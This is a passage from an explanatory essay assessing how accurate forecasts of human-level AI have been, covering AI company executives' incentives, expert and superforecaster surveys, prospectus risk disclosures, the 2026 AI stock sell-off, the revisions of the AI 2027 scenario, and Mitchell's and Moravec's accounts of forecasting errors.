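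Merchant's explanation fits the OpenAI of 2019 better than the Anthropic of 2026, which can show investors sales as well as a promise. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. But *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company has also committed to about $750 billion of computing. That is about eleven years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic needs investors to expect much more growth.

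A need for money could lead people to believe forecasts that benefit them financially, which a survey can test. It could also lead them to tell investors something they don't believe, and testing that requires comparing what executives say in different places.

### What company employees expect

If money distorted belief, employees of AI companies, many of whom own shares in them, should expect far faster progress than outsiders do. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues put the same questions to 69 economists, 27 research and engineering staff from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They reported the results in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

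Respondents assigned probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, in scenarios similar to those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerical worker, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability, but firms did not have to be using it. Respondents then forecast American economic growth, both overall and assuming rapid progress.

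| | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 (middle half of answers) | Median growth forecast, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7–20% | 2.5% a year | 3.5% a year |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 5–20% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 5–15% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 5–25% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

AI insiders and economists gave rapid progress nearly the same odds. Karger and colleagues' main results combine company staff with policy researchers, which could hide a difference between the two groups, though not a very large one. Only about a quarter of the 52 people in the combined group, or 13, gave rapid progress more than a 20% chance. Even if all 13 worked for AI companies, about half of the 27 company staff would still have put the chance at 20% or less.

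The insiders did stand out in how much they expected rapid progress to raise economic growth. They forecast 5.3% a year by the late 2040s, while economists forecast 3.5%. No group's median came near Nadella's 10%. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within groups than between them. They also found that experts disagreed about the economy mostly because they differed over the effects of capable AI, and less because they differed over when it would arrive.

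This is fairly good evidence against the idea that working at an AI company makes people believe superhuman machines are imminent, but the survey has weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts invited finished it. It took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, and the busiest or most ambitious company staff may have declined. It also closed before the summer's mathematical results. Finally, it reached researchers and engineers, while executives raise the money. Those executives may sound much surer of rapid progress in public than an engineer who privately gives it a 15% chance.

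### Early dates from people with nothing to sell

Some people without shares in an AI company give dates as early as the executives'. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. A year later he and his co-writers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at nearly everything around the end of 2027, about the time Amodei had named at Davos. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that he was 95% confident superhuman AI would arrive in five to 20 years, which means between 2028 and 2043.

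Both men campaign about the dangers of AI, so they have a reason to favor early dates, which make the danger sound urgent. Kokotajlo may also have joined OpenAI because he already expected AGI soon. But his shares cannot explain his forecast, because he was ready to lose them.

### What companies tell investors about risk

Comparing executives' speeches with their companies' legal documents gives a rough check on whether they say more in public than they would put in writing. A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus listing the risks to its business. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. Axios counted about 69,800 words in its risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

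Anthropic's prospectus largely matches Amodei's speeches on the dangers of AI. The company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) compares this warning with Amodei's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Mowshowitz thought the company still played down the danger by mentioning it briefly and treating most control problems as ordinary engineering. The prospectus is vaguer than Amodei, the chief executive, about code. He had told audiences that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, while Anthropic warns in the prospectus that models write "a large and growing share" of it.

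Anthropic was most cautious about money. It warned that it must make minimum payments on some computing contracts whatever the demand for its products, while customers can cut their use quickly. It had underestimated its computing needs in the past, but if it overestimated them now, it would be paying for expensive, idle equipment. Amodei gave Patel a similar reason in February for not buying more computing power.

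Lawyers write these sections to stop investors who lose money from claiming they weren't warned, so a listed risk may be very unlikely. A sceptic could also read the passages on extinction as advertising, because they make the technology sound powerful and therefore valuable. The business plan is harder to dismiss. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Executives who didn't believe this would have had good reason to leave it out of a document that investors can sue over.

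OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), so its list of risks did not become public then. The company had long warned its private investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

### What the law permits

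American law is more lenient toward a wrong forecast than toward a false statement about the present. A 1995 statute protects listed companies from investor lawsuits over a prediction if it came with meaningful warnings or if the investors cannot show that the speaker knew it was false. A long risk section therefore helps protect an optimistic speech. The statute does not cover initial public offerings, so a company has more reason to be careful in its first prospectus than at almost any other time.

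Tesla's promises about self-driving cars show how much legal room a company can have to make optimistic forecasts. In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The company began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using a small number of cars, each with an employee on board who could step in. In 2023 shareholders sued Tesla and Musk for misleading them about how well the technology worked and when it would be ready. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed their complaint in September 2024. She ruled that the law protected statements about future plans for the technology and that the shareholders had not adequately alleged fraud in the other statements.

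The ruling did not find that the forecasts were reasonable. In 2021 a Tesla engineer told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that a tweet by Musk about the technology did not match "engineering reality", according to the department's note of the call. Critics of AGI forecasts suspect that AI executives also make public promises their own engineers would not make. No comparable evidence has come to light about the AI companies' dates for AGI.

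The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has found it easier to act against "AI washing", or false claims about a company's current use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. The SEC said Delphia had advertised a system that learned from its clients' data when it had no such system. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. He had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, but the authorities alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

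The claim "we have AGI" is closer to these cases than "we will have it in three years" because it is about the present. It would still be hard to prove false without an agreed definition of AGI, and a court might well call it puffery, a boast that no reasonable investor relies on. In practice the law punishes lies about products but not predictions of AGI that prove too early.

### From trillion-dollar valuations to the sell-off

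Investors became much more optimistic between the autumn of 2025 and the summer of 2026. Microsoft's stake in October 2025 implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. In late May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. A few days later Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that three American companies might go public above $1 trillion within the year, which no company had ever done on an American exchange. By October investors expected so much that Mowshowitz described a 45% rise in Anthropic's revenue over three months as "not good growth". At that pace, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

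On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq Composite 5.5%, leaving the Nasdaq about 12% below its October record (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Nvidia fell 9% and its rival AMD 15%. Reuters attributed the fall to the Democrats' victory, which investors feared would slow the building of data centres, and to worries about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, reached a record. Oreskovic also linked the fall to voters, who had just rejected data centres in local ballots across the country (*Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026).

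Investors still bought Anthropic's shares in a record-breaking sale when it went public on 19 November, but AI stocks fell around the world the next morning, as Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) reported. The main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

A delay in building data centres could cause a fall of that size even if nobody changed their mind about what AI can do. Suppose a company is about to start earning a steady yearly profit from new data centres, and investors treat $1.10 a year from now as worth $1 today. If construction runs three years late, the present value of those profits is divided by 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33, so the share price should fall by about 25%.

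Reuters did not list a failure by an AI model among the causes, and OpenAI had published its 372 mathematical results only a month before. The Lisp machine crash of 1987 was not about the software either. The worry about returns does concern AI's usefulness, since it is partly a doubt about what customers will pay for. That doubt is about deployment, which was also where economists and AI insiders disagreed most in the Chicago Fed survey.

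The sell-off could still affect when AGI arrives. UBS, the Swiss bank, estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity that America expected to add in 2028. Forecasts of AGI by 2028 or 2029 mostly assume that computing power will keep growing at roughly its recent rate. If lenders or voters stop that growth, AGI may arrive later than the executives said, even if they were right about the technology.

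## How researchers and professional forecasters did

People who think company leaders' dates for human-level AI are too early usually point to surveys in which AI researchers give later dates. Since 2022, forecasting organisations have also run tournaments and panels that cover AI. Nobody can score the researchers' or forecasters' dates for human-level AI yet, but many of their shorter-range forecasts have resolved, and most of those about AI predicted slower progress than occurred.

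### The survey of 2,778 researchers

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it listed everyone who had published at six leading venues the year before and found email addresses for 92% of them. After testing paid and unpaid invitations, it offered everyone $50. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 15% of the 18,459 people with working addresses replied.

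A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, but the differences AI Impacts could measure suggest the opposite bias. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, people with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited. They expect human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given an earlier date. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gave sceptics little reason to refuse. The sample looks sound enough, and the wording of the questions is a much bigger problem.

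### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to forecast either when machines could do every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) or when they could do every occupation (full automation of labour). Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. But the forecasts were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, a gap of 69 years. Because the assignment was random, the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the two groups of researchers.

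As in the earlier surveys, half of each group named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the answers as they were before any curves were fitted to them.

| Median answer | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance reaches 50% | 20 | 70 |
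| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Depending on which version of the question they received, typical researchers gave human-level AI either even odds within 20 years or a 10% chance within 50. Grace and colleagues found that changing only the form of the answer doubled the time until researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from 17 years among those who named years to 34 among those who gave probabilities.

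Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations were so far apart, but the two groups were asked different things before the main question. The occupations group first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just chosen midwives has the hardest case in mind when they reach the main question, while "every task" doesn't suggest a particular example. The tasks group was also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could make its forecast a little earlier, though hardly by 69 years. Some of the occupations group may have been thinking of adoption, despite instructions not to.

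One job or task that is hard to automate is enough to delay either date, so neither shows when researchers expect machines to do *nearly* all intellectual work.

Adamczewski treats the two versions as one question, gives them equal weight, and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He uses the median researcher's probability in each year instead of the mean, a choice he says he has very little confidence in. Individual researchers disagreed widely, with the middle half giving chances from 1% to 60% for 2048.

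He also looked up 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported one of its dates for human-level AI, and six of those gave only the date for tasks, 2047. That is the earlier of two answers that the survey supports about equally well. If machines could do everything by 2035, the 2047 forecast would have been 12 years too late and the other forecast 81 years too late.

### Researchers on mathematics

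The researchers' worst miss so far was on mathematics. In 2023 they put even odds on AI solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. Todd reports that when AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054. The estimate was no earlier after a year of progress, though the two figures may not come from the same calculation. The proof for Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems, arrived about 28 years before the 2054 date.

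The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel did better on a less demanding question. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

Researchers have also made forecasts that were too early, at least by their own later judgement. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, researchers gave later dates for 15 in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed, from 2061 in 2016 to 2060 in 2022.

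### The tournament of 2022

If we know only the date by which a forecaster gave an event a 50% chance of happening, we can tell little about how surprised she should be when it comes early. That depends on the probability she gave to what happened, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. It asked them 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by 2025. The institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

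| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Top score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

An event with an 8.6% chance happens about one time in twelve, so the olympiad result alone does not show that the experts judged badly. Four such surprises are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would have been wrong on all four.

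The experts had an advantage on AI, but across the tournament's 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own subjects were almost equally accurate. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

Neither group beat two rules that need no expertise, one assuming that nothing will change and the other continuing the recent trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but no better than the trend. The rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But a trend line drawn in 2022 would not necessarily have predicted the olympiad gold.

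These forecasters expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't timid about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured from the air and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. These forecasts are more like forecasts of AI's deployment than of its test scores, because someone has to finance and build a hydrogen plant.

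### A good year for forecasters

A different set of forecasters, looking only one year ahead, came much closer. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey of forecasts for 2025 with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, analysed the answers a year later.

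| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
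| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high, and two were too low, though only the Cybench forecast was far too low. Several forecasters had reasoned that companies would be reluctant to publish high Cybench scores, since a model that did well on the test might also be good at real cyberattacks.

The respondents had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. That raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered afterwards had a much smaller increase left to predict. The respondents, who mostly came from the Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, also followed AI closely and expected unusually fast progress. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, while the 2,778 researchers had said 2047 under the same definition.

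Even so, they greatly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Starting from the correct figure, the more optimistic respondents would have tripled it to $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Their one clear overestimate outside the benchmarks was of public worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

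### Scoring the monthly panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 with a broader group of experts. In one of its first forecasts, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% since the survey closed.

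Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared its forecasts and his own with events.

| Question | Forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Software time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
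| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies, annualised, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion; Todd: $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

(His 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the institute's 33%, perhaps because the set of problems changes over time.)

His review is best known for concluding that only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. His account of his own mistakes is more useful. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether that would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

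He had also underestimated how quickly a low score can climb. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months would bring it to 10% two years after the first score, while doubling every six months would bring it to 32%. The doubling has to stop before 100%, but it has been the better guide in the early stages. Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

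A third mistake was about mathematics. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027, partly because he expected coming up with a new idea to be much harder for AI than answering very hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath.

An early tally like this one is bound to exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. A forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 is proved too low as soon as any model scores 40%, but a forecast of 99% cannot be proved too high until the year is over. In October every underestimate was already visible, but some overestimates, possibly including Todd's own $225 billion, could not be confirmed until the end of December. Dates for human-level AI have the opposite problem, because only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. The timing of the tally cannot explain the misses on programming and mathematics,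 where AI passed the panel's forecasts for 2030 as well as those for 2026.

### The revisions of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story, in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. Daniel Kokotajlo had written an earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said of it in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, "He got it all right", before listing the exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected America to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He had also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not come.

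Readers took 2027 for the group's expected date. It was the single year the group thought most likely, but their medians were later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. To see how the two can differ, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029, when the total chance reaches 50%. She would have no reason to be surprised if 2027 passed without AGI, because she gave that a 75% chance.

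*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, October 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 the previous January. But 2027 was not a median, and despite its title, the article gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, not AGI. It also says he expected AI to code autonomously only in the early 2030s. In February, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo had given the early 2030s as Lifland's median for autonomous coding and 2029 as Kokotajlo's. By October, Kokotajlo had moved his dates earlier again.

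Even so, the two men had found by February that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that if this continued, the takeover of AI research would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

Critics thought even 65% was generous. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, pointed out that the figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The most important quantity in the scenario was how much AI was speeding up AI companies' own research, and the scenario's authors had estimated the actual figure at 17% of their prediction. One of them replied that the companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction.

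Forecasts then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. He had also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

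That second change was a judgement, not a measurement, and at four months per doubling it accounted for about half a year. The forecast also depended on the doublings speeding up. The longest horizon at 80% success reached 3 hours that April. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, a little over nine doublings away, so a steady four-month pace would reach it around mid-2029, not mid-2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this was a "huge" weakness of the method, since nobody knows which time horizon would be enough and people disagree strongly about whether the trend should accelerate. They turned to measuring how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the excess over normal speed is 0.5, and the new method assumes that this excess keeps doubling at a steady rate until it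 reaches the level of an automated coder. Their forecast dates became slightly earlier.

In November forecasts became much earlier, mainly because of one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks working with the company's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier rate, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

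Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was now speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The term means that a company would prefer a staff made up only of AIs to the best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

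| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Whole group: a superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

Less than three months before the November update, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 times by November. Either the model or METR's estimate could have been wrong, and the group mostly concluded that it was the model. When they kept only the model's simulated futures that agreed with METR's estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All these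 dates depend on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. If Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.4 times instead of two, and AI still accounted for 80% of it, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3 times.

Between February and November, by the group's own estimates, the speed-up from AI rose from a sixth of what the scenario predicted to well above the prediction. Some of that rise is probably real, but such swings also show how poorly anyone can measure the speed-up, even from inside a company. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

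### From benchmarks to human-level AI

Forecasters who expected AI to master benchmarks later than it did may also have set their dates for human-level AI too late, but how much too late depends on what they thought would happen in between. Suppose that in September 2025 a forecaster expected AI to master FrontierMath in five years and reach human level 17 years after that, in 2047. AI mastered FrontierMath in one year. If she still expects other obstacles, such as robotics, to take 17 years, her new date is 2043. If she thinks everything is moving five times as fast as she had supposed, the 17 years shrink to about three and a half, and her new date is 2030.

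In the survey for 2025, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 had made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still give a late date, as Epoch AI explains. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, differ by decades on AGI, largely because Erdil doubts that benchmark scores are a good guide to how close it is. RE-Bench, for instance, sets tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things going on at once. The 2022 tournament also found no link between accuracy on its resolved questions and people's views of long-term risks, though those views were about catastrophes, not dates.

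Some of the supposed gap between test results and real ability has closed. Todd had expected a wide gap in mathematics, but within a year AI went from doing hard exercises to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. AI revenue also exceeded nearly everyone's forecasts, which suggests that customers find the systems useful in practice. However, METR's evidence of acceleration comes largely from tasks with clear answers, and GPT-6 Astra's results on practical office work are far below its results in mathematics. On balance, the record is a good reason to move the researchers' dates earlier, but it gives little indication of how many years earlier.

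Sceptical researchers often say that scaling up current approaches will not produce AGI. In a 2025 AAAI survey, 76% of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that it would, according to Voss. The question gave no date, and a researcher could give that answer and still expect AGI by 2032 from some new method, so neither the benchmarks nor the mathematics results can prove the 76% wrong. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. For example, training models by rewarding correct answers was new to many people in 2024 and routine by 2026.

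Tim Dettmers, who researches efficient AI hardware, gave the sceptics a testable forecast in December 2025. He predicted that progress would stall by 2027, because each generation of chips brings a smaller improvement. One generation of Nvidia's processors tripled performance while using 1.7 times the power. The next multiplied performance by 2.5, but again used 1.7 times the power and also needed twice the chip area. If METR is even roughly right, progress was speeding up ten months after he wrote.

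The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. In spring 2026, the superforecasters on the institute's own panel expected AGI around 2047 if it came this century. That is much later than the Metaculus date, though the definitions differ.

The 2022 tournament will also provide a rough check, because one of its questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

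## Causes that recur across the cases

Most explanations of why people expect too much of AI rest on quotations from people who were wrong, and it is easy to find a quotation that fits. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists Claude Shannon among the early optimists, accurately quoting him as saying in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot in 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser, also quoting him accurately, put him among the cautious because Shannon wrote two years later that machines smarter than people were a long way off.

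An explanation therefore needs more than a good example. Two explanations already have some support. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to publish a date, and company leaders gain from predicting early dates. But neither explains why a sincere person with nothing to gain would expect human-level AI too soon. The other explanations are about how people reason about machines, what they read, and what they confuse.

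### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blamed overconfident forecasts on four mistaken assumptions. She made this argument in a mid-2021 paper, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

One recurring cause is the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Bar-Hillel called this the first-step fallacy, and Dreyfus made the term known. When a program does something that takes intelligence in a person, people count it as progress toward human-level AI and wrongly expect more work of the same kind to cover the rest. Journalists hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, but it could only play chess, and today's language models work differently.

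Another of Mitchell's examples, the description of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence, has held up better. Larger models built on the same principle, with further training added, have since written software and proved open conjectures. Mitchell was right that GPT-3's success didn't guarantee this, but someone who treated GPT-3 as a first step in 2021 would have forecast the next five years better than someone who didn't. GPT-3 came from a single method that was improving at many tasks at once as the models grew, which is much better evidence of progress toward general intelligence than Deep Blue's success at one task.

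Mitchell's second fallacy, that what is easy for people is easy for machines, is discussed at more length below. Her third is the "wishful mnemonic", a term from Drew McDermott, who also described an AI winter at the 1984 panel. In 1976 he criticized researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince themselves that it understood anything. Mitchell extended the complaint to benchmarks. When machines beat people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, headlines announced that computers were better than humans at reading, although the test covered a very limited kind of reading and a model could score well by using statistical shortcuts. The warning still holds for many tests. In mathematics, though, high benchmark scores came shortly before real discoveries, so those benchmarks were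 fairly named.

The fourth assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a powerful enough computer could have it without a body. Mitchell cited research suggesting that people build even abstract concepts on physical experience. Progress since 2021 has weakened this objection more than the others. Language models have no bodies, yet they hold conversations, use common sense that no one wrote down for them, and prove theorems. A body may still matter for physical work, which machines mostly cannot do.

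All four of Mitchell's accounts of how a forecaster could go wrong are plausible. But she supports them with quotations, which cannot show how often forecasters reason this way, or whether those who do are wrong more often than others.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could easily do well on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have had perhaps a billion years to perfect seeing and moving, and people do both without noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because people are still bad at it.

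If Moravec was right, what people find difficult is a poor guide to what is difficult for machines. Simon held that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than the tenth of a second you need to recognise your mother, which left out perception. As late as 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng thought AI could probably automate, then or soon after, any mental task that takes a person less than a second.

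Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than expected. Five years later, AI is best known for conversation, self-driving cars are carrying passengers, and housekeeping robots are still rare.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. He thinks it comes from the tasks researchers choose to discuss. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 are easy for both people and machines, like tic-tac-toe, and 40 are hard for both, like predicting share prices. Another 10 are easy only for people and 10 only for machines. A task's difficulty for people then predicts its difficulty for machines in 80 of the 100 cases. But researchers find those 80 uninteresting because they have either solved them or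 given up on them, so they discuss the other 20, where the prediction always fails. The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* instead attributes the paradox to people forgetting the cases that turned out as they expected.

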